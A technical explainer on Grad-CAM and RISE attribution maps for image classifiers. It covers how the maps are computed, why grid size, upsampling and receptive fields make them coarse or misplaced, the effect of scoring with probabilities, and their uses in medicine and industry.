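# Grad-CAM and RISE attribution maps and why they appear blurry and imprecise

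## What an attribution map is and what it is used for

An attribution map is an array of numbers laid over an image. Each number measures how much that place in the image contributed to the output of a neural network, usually an image classifier. People also call it a saliency map, or a heatmap when it is in colour, typically red fading to blue. Grad-CAM (2016) and RISE (2018) are two of the best-known methods for making one. Their maps have soft edges, and the highlighted area often extends well beyond the object in the predicted class.

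*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), the paper that introduced the method, gives the example of a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard image classifier, reported a cow. The map for "cow" was red over the one black sheep in the flock, so the classifier had mistaken that animal for a cow. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may have contained few black sheep. This is a sensible guess, but the map is not evidence for it, because the red patch covers the animal's colour, outline and head, and any of these could have caused the mistake. To find out which, someone would have to recolour the sheep and run the classifier again, or check the training set.

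An attribution map helps show which part of an image mattered to the network, but not which feature in that part mattered or why. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues concede that their heatmap easily finds the cat in a picture but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. Finer detail would help here by showing the stripes, but in general the viewer would still have to guess what kind of feature the model picked up in the marked region, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) warns that some maps are nearly identical for every class, often because they mostly trace edges, and that a reader who sees only the map for the correct class cannot tell. Grad-CAM and RISE both produce a separate map for each class, so it is easy to compare two.

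### From pixels to a class score

A network receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The layer then usually sets negative sums to zero, an operation called ReLU. The result is a new grid, called the filter's feature map, and each position in it is a cell. The network examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) has 96 filters in its first layer, so that layer produces 96 feature maps. The next layer's filters run over those maps instead of the pixels, and each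 later layer runs over the maps from the layer before it. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responds to corners and edges, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects such as keyboards.

The grids get smaller in later layers. A filter that moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2) produces a grid half as wide and half as high. Pooling also shrinks the grid, by keeping one value, often the largest, from each small neighbourhood. The sizes below come from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the ResNet family.

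| Stage of a ResNet | Grid | Block of pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 1 × 1 |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 2 × 2 |
| Second stage | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 |
| Third stage | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 |
| Fourth stage | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 |
| Fifth stage | 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 |

At the top of the network, a 7 by 7 grid represents all 50,176 pixels of the image. In VGG16, an older network used in many experiments on these maps, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid. The layers that respond to whole objects therefore record location least precisely.

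From the last feature maps the network computes one number per class, the class score, also known as the logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With $S_c$ for the score of class $c$,

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}.$$

The probability of a class can change even when its score does not, because it also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose a network with two classes gives "dog" a score of 6 and "cat" a score of 4. The probability of "cat" is then about 12%. If something lowers the dog score to 3 and leaves the cat score at 4, the probability of "cat" rises to 73%, although the evidence for a cat has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the score for this reason when generating images to maximise a class. Grad-CAM also uses the score. RISE normally uses the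 probability, so hiding a dog can make the remaining parts of the picture count in favour of "cat".

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as an input changes. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the cat score by 0.002, the gradient of the score at that pixel is 0.2. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient for every pixel, or for every cell of a feature map, in one backward pass. If a classifier only multiplied each pixel by a weight and added the results, the gradient would equal the weight and fully describe the pixel's effect on the score. In a deep network, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes around one particular image. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of these methods, stresses that this local sensitivity need not match causal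 contribution. For example, a region may have pushed the score up until it levelled off. The gradient there is then close to zero, even though the score would collapse without the region.

### The methods before Grad-CAM and RISE

Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient most directly. They computed it for each pixel, dropped the sign, and kept the largest of the three colour values. The resulting map is as fine as the image and takes a single backward pass. Because the sign is dropped, the map doesn't distinguish pixels that count against the class from those that count for it. The map might also capture only the most distinctive part of an object, so to outline whole objects they added a step that extended the marked area to regions of similar colour.

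Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, which requires no gradients. Where the probability fell, the square was hiding something the classifier relied on. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball" as long as the ball stayed visible. In a picture of a car, the feature map with the strongest response reacted to lettering on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore does not prove that the output depends on it. This technique, called occlusion, tests that dependence directly, but it requires running the network again for each position of the square and cannot resolve anything much smaller than the square.

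Class activation mapping, or CAM, came next. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, which appeared at a conference in 2016, worked with networks that sum each final feature map over all its cells and then combine the sums into class scores. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k^c$ the weight of that feature map for class $c$. Leaving out a constant, the score is

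$$S_c = \sum_k \Big( w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \Big) = \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

The only step is to swap the order of the two sums. The last bracket is then the value of the map at one cell, and the values of all the cells add up exactly to the class score. Upsampling the map, which means interpolating between cells to stretch it to the size of the photograph, gives the familiar coloured patch. The split is exact only because the network computes the score from the feature maps using just a sum and a set of weights. Many networks have further layers in between. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases.

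Grad-CAM removes that restriction by taking its weights from averaged gradients, so it works on an ordinary, unmodified convolutional network, though it still needs access to the network's internals. RISE builds on occlusion and needs only the network's outputs. It runs the network thousands of times, hiding many random parts of the image each time. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, put RISE and occlusion in one family but distinguish them by how they summarise the results. Occlusion measures how much the output drops when one patch is hidden, while RISE averages the output over the trials in which a given pixel was visible.

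The choice between Grad-CAM and RISE often depends on whether the user has access to the model's internals. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program from a vendor may only be able to submit images and read the answers. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, note that methods like RISE still work in that situation but need thousands of runs for one tissue slide. Grad-CAM needs one forward run and part of a backward one.

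### Three faults in one complaint

"Blurry and imprecise" runs together three faults with different causes.

One reason Grad-CAM maps look blurry is their low resolution. A map computed on a 7 by 7 grid contains 49 numbers, and upsampling only fills in smooth transitions between them. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, fed 64 by 64 pixel images to a network called Swin-Tiny, whose final grid then measures 2 by 2, so the Grad-CAM map consists of four numbers. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence that a coarser grid makes it harder to locate objects. They used each network's maps to draw boxes around objects, and counted a failure if none of five attempts had both the right class and a well-placed box. A version of the network GoogLeNet with a 14 by 14 grid failed on 43.0% of images. The original, with a 7 by 7 grid, failed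 on 49.3%, even though it was the better classifier. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the grid, which is plausible, but the two versions also differed in some of their layers.

RISE draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same image with the same network give somewhat different maps, though the difference shrinks as the number of masks grows. Grad-CAM has no random step, so any oddities in its map will normally reappear on a second run, and averaging several runs will not remove them.

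The most serious fault in an attribution map is colour on parts of the image that the network did not use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM for this fault on a network that could not use part of the image. They took a variant of VGG16 and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower part of the last feature maps to the rest of the network, so that nothing in the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could affect the output. The network still learned to classify photographs well, with the correct label among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time. Grad-CAM nonetheless coloured parts of the blocked strip, an error that sharpening the map would not correct.

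An attribution map can look wrong even when it accurately shows what the model used. If a classifier has learned to recognise cows by the grass they stand on, a good map will mark the grass, and the viewer will think the map has missed the cow. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used, as opposed to what a person would expect it to use. Comparing a map with outlines drawn by experts does not measure faithfulness. In *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs*, Jones Ortega, Memon and colleagues (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps with tumours outlined by specialists. They state that their figures describe spatial correspondence and not faithfulness.

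### Who uses the maps

Developers use attribution maps to find mistakes like the black sheep. In a second example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet50 gave a photograph of two birds a 39% probability of containing a person, and the map placed most of the evidence for a person on the bird on the left. A coarse map is often good enough here, because the developer only needs to tell which bird the evidence came from and can follow up with other tests.

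Attribution maps have more recently been used in factories. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes an inspection system that shows machine operators a Grad-CAM map next to each surface defect it reports. Jia and colleagues worked on semiconductor wafers, where the map is meant to let an engineer check that the classifier relies on the defect pattern and not on incidental details of position. They complain that most papers in the field only display heatmaps that look right, and they used RISE as an independent check on the Grad-CAM maps.

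Medicine is probably the field with the most published uses of attribution maps. The review *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* found that 163 of 305 studies that explained a model after training did so with visual maps, including Grad-CAM. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of an explanation method, 36 of which were Grad-CAM. Some studies report large benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. But the radiologists had already seen every image once before they saw the heatmaps, and the second look might have helped by itself.

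Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from images that *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, had classified correctly, and found visible attention to artefacts in 9 of them. Opinion is divided on whether clinicians need such maps. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology rated explainability as recommended for AI-based biomarkers, but rated matters such as performance and generalisability as essential.

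When an attribution map doesn't highlight the expected region, it can be hard to tell why, as a brain tumour study from November 2026 shows. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) trained six networks on public MRI scans and made maps with five methods, including Grad-CAM but not RISE. The maps changed when Asare scrambled the networks' weights, as they should. But they were poor at locating the tumours that experts had outlined, even though every network classified at least 94.5% of the test images correctly. The maps may have been too coarse, or they may have highlighted regions the networks never used. They may also have correctly shown that the networks relied on something other than the tumours. Nearly all the tumour-free scans came from a single source, so a network could have learned to tell some of the classes apart by the look of the scan,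 making little use of the tumour.

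## Computing a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. To make a map, the user chooses a convolutional layer and a class to explain.

### The procedure

The network first classifies the image as usual, and the program keeps the feature maps of a chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 feature maps in ResNet50 and 512 in VGG16.

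The user then picks a class $c$, usually the one the network predicted, and takes its score $S_c$. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) used the predicted class even when it was wrong, because the aim is to explain the network's decision. When ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, the "hammerhead" map marked only the shark's tail. Grad-CAM can also explain outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for the answer "red" marked the red lower part, and the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap.

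Backpropagation now gives the gradient of the score at every cell of every feature map. It can stop at the chosen layer, since Grad-CAM doesn't need gradients for the pixels. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the cells of each feature map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid (49 for a 7 by 7 grid), and $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$. A positive weight means that increasing the values in that feature map would, on average, raise the score for class $c$.

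The last formula multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} \Big), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(x, 0).$$

$L^c_{ij}$ is the value of the finished map at one cell. For display, the program upsamples the map to the size of the photograph, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, turns them into colours and lays them over the photograph.

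### An example by hand

Suppose the layer has only two feature maps, each 2 by 2, and the class is "cat". The first filter responds to whiskers and the second to floppy ears. If the gradients for the first map are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, its weight is their average, 0.5. If the gradient for the second map is -1 in every cell, its weight is -1. The weighted sum is

$$0.5 \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} - 1 \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{bmatrix},$$

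and ReLU leaves

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The map is bright in the upper left, where the whiskers are. The -2 in the lower right was evidence against "cat" because the network detected a floppy ear there, possibly a dog's, and a stronger response to it would have lowered the cat score. ReLU sets this cell to 0, the same value as the two cells where neither filter responded, so a viewer can't tell a region that counted against the class from one that made no difference.

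Selvaraju and colleagues recover the negative evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients and repeating the calculation. In this example, that gives weights of -0.5 and 1 and a map with a single 2 in the lower right. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in the marked region should increase the network's confidence in the class.

### When Grad-CAM equals class activation mapping

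Class activation mapping (CAM), the older method, uses the classifier's own weights where Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients. The two give the same map, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor, if the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Global average pooling replaces each final feature map by the average of its cells. The linear layer multiplies each average by a weight $w_k^c$, adds the products, and adds a constant $b_c$. ResNet50 ends this way. Its class score is

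$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \Big( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \Big).$$

As in the derivation of CAM, swapping the two sums splits the score between the cells. Only $b_c$ belongs to no particular place.

To get Grad-CAM's weights, differentiate the score with respect to one cell:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$ or $j$, so every cell of a feature map has the same gradient. Averaging leaves that gradient unchanged, which gives $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c / Z$. On a 7 by 7 grid, a classifier weight of 0.98 becomes a Grad-CAM weight of 0.02. All the weights shrink by the same factor of 49, so rescaling the map for display removes the difference. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the network sums the cells without dividing by $Z$, so the two sets of weights are identical.

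For such a network, Grad-CAM splits the score exactly between cells, as CAM does, before ReLU removes the negative values. But VGG16 has three more layers between its last feature maps and the score, so the gradient usually differs from cell to cell, and averaging it can put colour in the wrong place. The same is true of a ResNet if the user picks an earlier layer.

### Which layer

The choice of layer is a trade-off, because deep layers recognise whole objects but locate them only coarsely. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise. When they made maps for "tiger cat" from successively shallower layers of VGG16 and AlexNet, the maps showed the cat's location less and less accurately. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between most neighbouring layers but a lot where the grid size or the number of feature maps changed.

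An earlier layer can still be useful for finding parts of an object. *RSI-Grad-CAM* (Lucas, Lerma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a variant that adds up gradients over a series of images running from black to the real photograph. For a picture of several guitar picks, its map from the last block of a VGG network covered the whole group, while the map from the block before it marked individual picks. Both maps explain the same prediction, so readers need to know which layer a published heatmap came from to interpret it.

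### Score or probability

Grad-CAM is meant to use the class score. Some public code uses the probability instead, as Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, discovered. Cai worked out exactly how the two maps are related. Write $M_c$ for the map of class $c$ computed from its score, before ReLU, and $P_c$ for the probability of the class. The map computed from the probability is then

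$$M_c^{\text{prob}} = P_c \sum_{j \neq c} P_j \, (M_c - M_j).$$

A probability-based Grad-CAM map compares the map for the chosen class with the map for every other class, giving more weight to the more probable classes. A region that raises two classes' scores equally cancels out when those classes are compared. In a picture of a cat and a boxer dog, Cai's score-based map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability-based map did not.

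The drawback is that the whole map shrinks towards zero when the network is very sure, because $P_c$ is then close to 1 and every other $P_j$ is close to 0. This effect is called saturation. With only one other class, the factor in front of the difference is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, but only about 0.001 when the chosen class has 99.9%. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The probability-based map failed to show the animal, while the score-based map marked it correctly.

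The shrinking matters because programs add a small constant to the divisor when they rescale a map, to avoid dividing by zero. Without this constant, rescaling in exact arithmetic would stretch even a tiny map back to full brightness. Lucas and colleagues used $10^{-8}$. If the values of a map span only $10^{-10}$, the constant is 100 times larger, and the brightest point of the displayed map reaches about 1% of full brightness. They tested 12,525 ImageNet photographs that the network VGG-19 had classified correctly, computing the maps from its probabilities, and found that nearly black Grad-CAM maps appeared when the network was most confident, with a probability close to 1. Removing the softmax avoids this problem, although saturation can also occur inside the network.

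Lerma and Lucas conclude that two networks could make identical predictions and still have very different score-based maps, which is a theoretical objection to using scores. This is because adding the same quantity to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity depends on the image, it changes the scores' gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a network altered so that one corner of its last grid feeds into every score. The network's predictions and probability-based Grad-CAM maps stayed the same, but its score-based maps became badly distorted.

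That network had been tampered with on purpose, and it is unclear how often ordinary training produces anything similar. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities but think that Grad-CAM may do better with scores, because of saturation. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports better results for CAM-type methods with probabilities. Cai compromises by adding the score to the logarithm of the probability and taking the gradient of the sum. This keeps the comparison with other classes and gives the score-based map when the network is very sure. If a map is empty, the first thing to check is whether the code used the probability.

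### What ReLU and rescaling hide

The main argument for ReLU is that it helps the map locate objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the share of ImageNet photographs in which the map failed to locate the object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Replacing the average gradient with the largest one raised it only to 59.96%. But a map that locates the labelled object well can still explain the decision poorly if the network also used evidence against the class. Cai agrees with Grad-CAM's placement of ReLU after the sum, but suggests that the map before ReLU is the full explanation.

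Rescaling discards the strength of the evidence. The map in the worked example had a peak of 2, which becomes 1 for display. A map with a peak of 0.02 in the same cell would look the same. Two maps for different classes of the same image can therefore look equally convincing even if one peak was a hundred times higher. Putting both on a common scale, or printing the original maximum beside each, would fix this. In one of their tests, Selvaraju and colleagues used the unscaled maximum to decide whether a class was present in the image.

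Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The probabilities of the correct dog and cat classes fell below $10^{-16}$, yet the maps for those classes still marked the right animals. They count this robustness to the changes as a strength of Grad-CAM, but it also means that a clear map for a class is not evidence that the network gave that class a high probability.

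### Grad-CAM on a vision transformer

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which lack the usual convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. The standard model ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each. An extra class token collects information from the patches through attention, an operation in each layer that lets every token take in information from all the others. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the class token.

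To apply Grad-CAM, a program sets the class token aside and arranges the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order of the patches. The first number of every token then forms one feature map, the second number another, and so on, and both formulas work as before. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) describes this method, taking the tokens from the last linear layer of the final transformer block. That layer works only if the classifier uses the patch tokens directly. A standard ViT classifies from the class token alone, and no attention step follows that layer, so the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token. Their gradients are therefore zero, and the map would be empty.

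Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, saw nearly blank maps of this kind when they ran ViT-B/16 on a photograph of a terrier. A common workaround, used in the popular library pytorch-grad-cam, is to take the tokens just before an attention step, while they can still influence the class token. But a user could also take them from several other points in each of the twelve layers, or use the attention values instead, and could average the gradients in more than one way. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for this one model. On the terrier photograph, some marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like negatives of the expected map. Middle layers often gave more believable maps than the last one.

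With so many maps available, researchers could pick the most convincing one, even without meaning to, and readers would have no way of knowing. Wall and colleagues checked 175 papers that had used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited nothing for the method. Only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work that had adapted Grad-CAM to transformers. The sample came from a few computer vision and machine learning venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, such as in medical journals.

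Some vision transformers average their patch tokens and feed the result to one linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that plain class activation mapping applies directly to these models, with the same algebra as for ResNet50. But a bright cell may not mean that the evidence was in that patch. Eshghi and colleagues stress that convolution keeps information local, whereas attention carries it over long distances, so by the last layer a token can contain a lot of information about other parts of the image.

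### Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so Selvaraju and colleagues combined them with guided backpropagation, which produces detailed, pixel-level images. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) had introduced guided backpropagation to show what the units in a network respond to.

Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass treats ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever the input to the ReLU was negative on the forward pass. Deconvolution, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, blocks it wherever the gradient itself is negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it in either case. The table shows what each method passes on in three situations.

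| Input to ReLU | Gradient from the layer above | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| -1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | -0.6 | -0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures are much cleaner, because signals that would reduce the response under study never reach the pixels. But the result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge, so its values don't measure how much a pixel affects the score. The pictures also depend very little on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the pictures for "cat" and "dog" were almost indistinguishable in a photograph containing both animals.

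Guided Grad-CAM upsamples the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture. The coarse map hides the dog and leaves the cat's stripes, ears and eyes visible. The stripes come from the guided backpropagation picture, which would be nearly the same for "boxer", so they don't explain why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, although they seem to. Guided Grad-CAM later failed tests that plain Grad-CAM passed, which checked whether a map changes when the network's weights are scrambled.

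At the time, the main evidence for Guided Grad-CAM was two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the first, 43 workers saw visualisations of photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and had to say which kind each visualisation showed. The study used 90 combinations of photograph and object, and each visualisation received nine ratings. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would have given 50%, so guided backpropagation didn't help workers tell the objects apart, and Guided Grad-CAM helped modestly. The study didn't include plain Grad-CAM, so we can't tell from it whether the added detail helped or whether the coarse map alone would have done as well.

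In the second study, 54 workers compared visualisations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG16, using only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from -2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG16). The average was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation, so most of the preference for VGG16 was present without Grad-CAM. The workers were judging how sensible the pictures looked, not how faithful they were to the networks.

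To test how faithfully the maps reflect what the network relied on, Selvaraju and colleagues compared them with the effects of hiding patches in 2,510 images. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order of importance and 0 no relation, was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.254 for plain Grad-CAM. The sharper Guided Grad-CAM maps were therefore hardly any more faithful.

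## Why a Grad-CAM map is coarse and can mark the wrong place

Guided Grad-CAM adds fine lines to a Grad-CAM map but does not correct the map's errors. The Grad-CAM map is coarse because its grid has few cells and upsampling spreads each cell's value towards its neighbours. It can also highlight the wrong place, because each cell responds to a much larger area of the image than the block it represents, and because Grad-CAM averages gradients that may differ from cell to cell.

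### The size of a cell

The cells of ResNet50's 7 by 7 grid are 32 pixels apart, so its map has one number for every 1,024 pixels of the input image. The cells of VGG16's 14 by 14 grid are 16 pixels apart, so its map has one number for every 256 pixels. Programs usually shrink a photograph before classifying it, so a cell can cover many more pixels in the original. In a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, each ResNet50 cell spans about 570 pixels of the width.

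Whether this coarseness matters depends on what the viewer wants to know. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dermatologist who has to judge whether the border of a skin lesion is irregular. A mole 60 pixels wide spans about two of ResNet50's cells, so the map can show roughly where the mole is but no detail of its border.

### What upsampling adds

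Selvaraju and colleagues upsample the map with bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells. Suppose only one cell has a value, $v$, and neighbouring cells are $g$ pixels apart. At a point $x$ pixels to the side of that cell's centre and $y$ pixels above or below it, the upsampled value is

$$v \, \max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{|x|}{g}\Big) \max\Big(0,\, 1 - \frac{|y|}{g}\Big).$$

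This is tent-shaped along a horizontal line through the centre. With $g = 32$, the tent is 64 pixels wide at the base and 32 pixels wide at half its height. An object 10 pixels wide that activates a single cell therefore looks 32 pixels wide at half brightness, and nothing on a 7 by 7 grid can look smaller. The area above half brightness is about 630 pixels, compared with 100 for a 10 by 10 object. On a 14 by 14 grid, all the widths halve.

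Interpolation also limits how closely a box drawn from the map can fit an object. Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes around the largest connected region above 15% of the map's maximum. When only one cell is active, this rule gives a box 54 pixels wide on a 7 by 7 grid and 27 pixels wide on VGG16's grid, however small the object is.

The brightest point of the upsampled map always lies at the centre of a cell, because each upsampled value is a weighted average of cell values and can't exceed the largest of them. On a 7 by 7 grid, the peak can therefore be in only 49 places. Even if the right cell is the brightest, the peak can be 16 pixels away from the object horizontally and another 16 vertically. Two small objects in neighbouring cells merge into one ridge, with no dip between them if the cells are equally bright. The map can show two objects as separate only if a dimmer cell lies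 between their cells, so the centres of the two bright cells must be at least 64 pixels apart on this grid.

In a finished Grad-CAM map, a gradual change of colour along a dog's back is a linear interpolation between two values from a grid of 49, though it looks like a measurement of how much each part of the back counted. Morbidelli, Carrera and colleagues, in *Augmented Grad-CAM*, attribute the poor localisation of these maps to upsampling by factors such as 32, and Domeniconi and colleagues add that interpolation creates artefacts and obscures detail. But interpolation doesn't destroy any detail, since the 49 values never contained it. Showing each grid cell as a block of one flat colour would convey the same information and let the viewer see how little there is.

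### What one cell responds to

So far the calculation has assumed that a bright cell means something in that cell's block. But a cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it, is much larger than the block. Each filter combines several neighbouring positions of the layer below, each of which combines several positions of the layer below that, and so on down to the pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the field for a network whose layers form a single chain:

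$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. The product is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the input to layer $l$, so a filter of the same width adds more to the receptive field in a deeper layer.

In VGG16, a cell in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field 196 pixels wide. The network has five stages of 3×3 convolutions, separated by 2×2 pooling layers. Starting from one pixel, the convolutions in the five stages widen the field by 4, 8, 24, 48 and 96 pixels, and the four pooling layers widen it by 1, 2, 4 and 8. Araujo and colleagues list 212 pixels for VGG16 because they include a fifth pooling layer, which comes after the layer Grad-CAM normally uses. With a 196-pixel field, a central cell can respond to 77% of the image, but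 Grad-CAM assigns its value to a block of 16 by 16 pixels, or 0.5% of the image.

ResNet50 has a reported receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, so each of the 49 cells in its final feature map can respond to every pixel. In principle, something in the top right corner of the image could activate the cell in the bottom left.

In practice, a cell responds mostly to the middle of its receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains this by counting the paths from each pixel to the cell. In a one-dimensional example with two layers and filters 3 wide, the central pixel can reach the cell through three positions in the first layer's output, the pixels beside it through two, and the outermost pixels through only one, so the counts are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. A third layer makes them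 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1, and with more layers they approach a bell curve. The curve's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the curve covers a smaller fraction of the field as the network gets deeper.

The proof covers simplified networks, but measurements on trained networks also show that the effective field is much smaller than the theoretical one. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label street scenes. Its cells had a theoretical field of 505 pixels, but their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after. Earlier, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported an effective field of about 70 pixels in an older, AlexNet-type network with a theoretical field of 195. Zhou and colleagues measured this by covering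 small patches of an image one at a time and recording how much a filter's response changed.

*Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used a similar procedure on VGG16, as part of an object detector. The table gives the paper's results for the last convolution in four VGG16 stages, next to the block each cell represents.

| VGG16 stage | Block per cell (pixels) | Theoretical field (pixels) | Measured field (pixels) |
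|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 2 | 14 | 9.8 |
| Third | 4 | 40 | 25.4 |
| Fourth | 8 | 92 | 54.1 |
| Fifth | 16 | 196 | 104.2 |

At the last layer, the measured field is about half as wide as the theoretical one but still 6.5 times as wide as the block. These figures depend on how much influence a pixel must have to be counted. Xiang and colleagues counted pixels where covering the image changed the response by more than average, while Luo and colleagues counted pixels with at least about 5% of the central pixel's influence. The street-scene network is probably the closest comparison for ResNet50. If ResNet50's cells also have an effective field of around 150 pixels, each one draws on a region nearly five cells wide.

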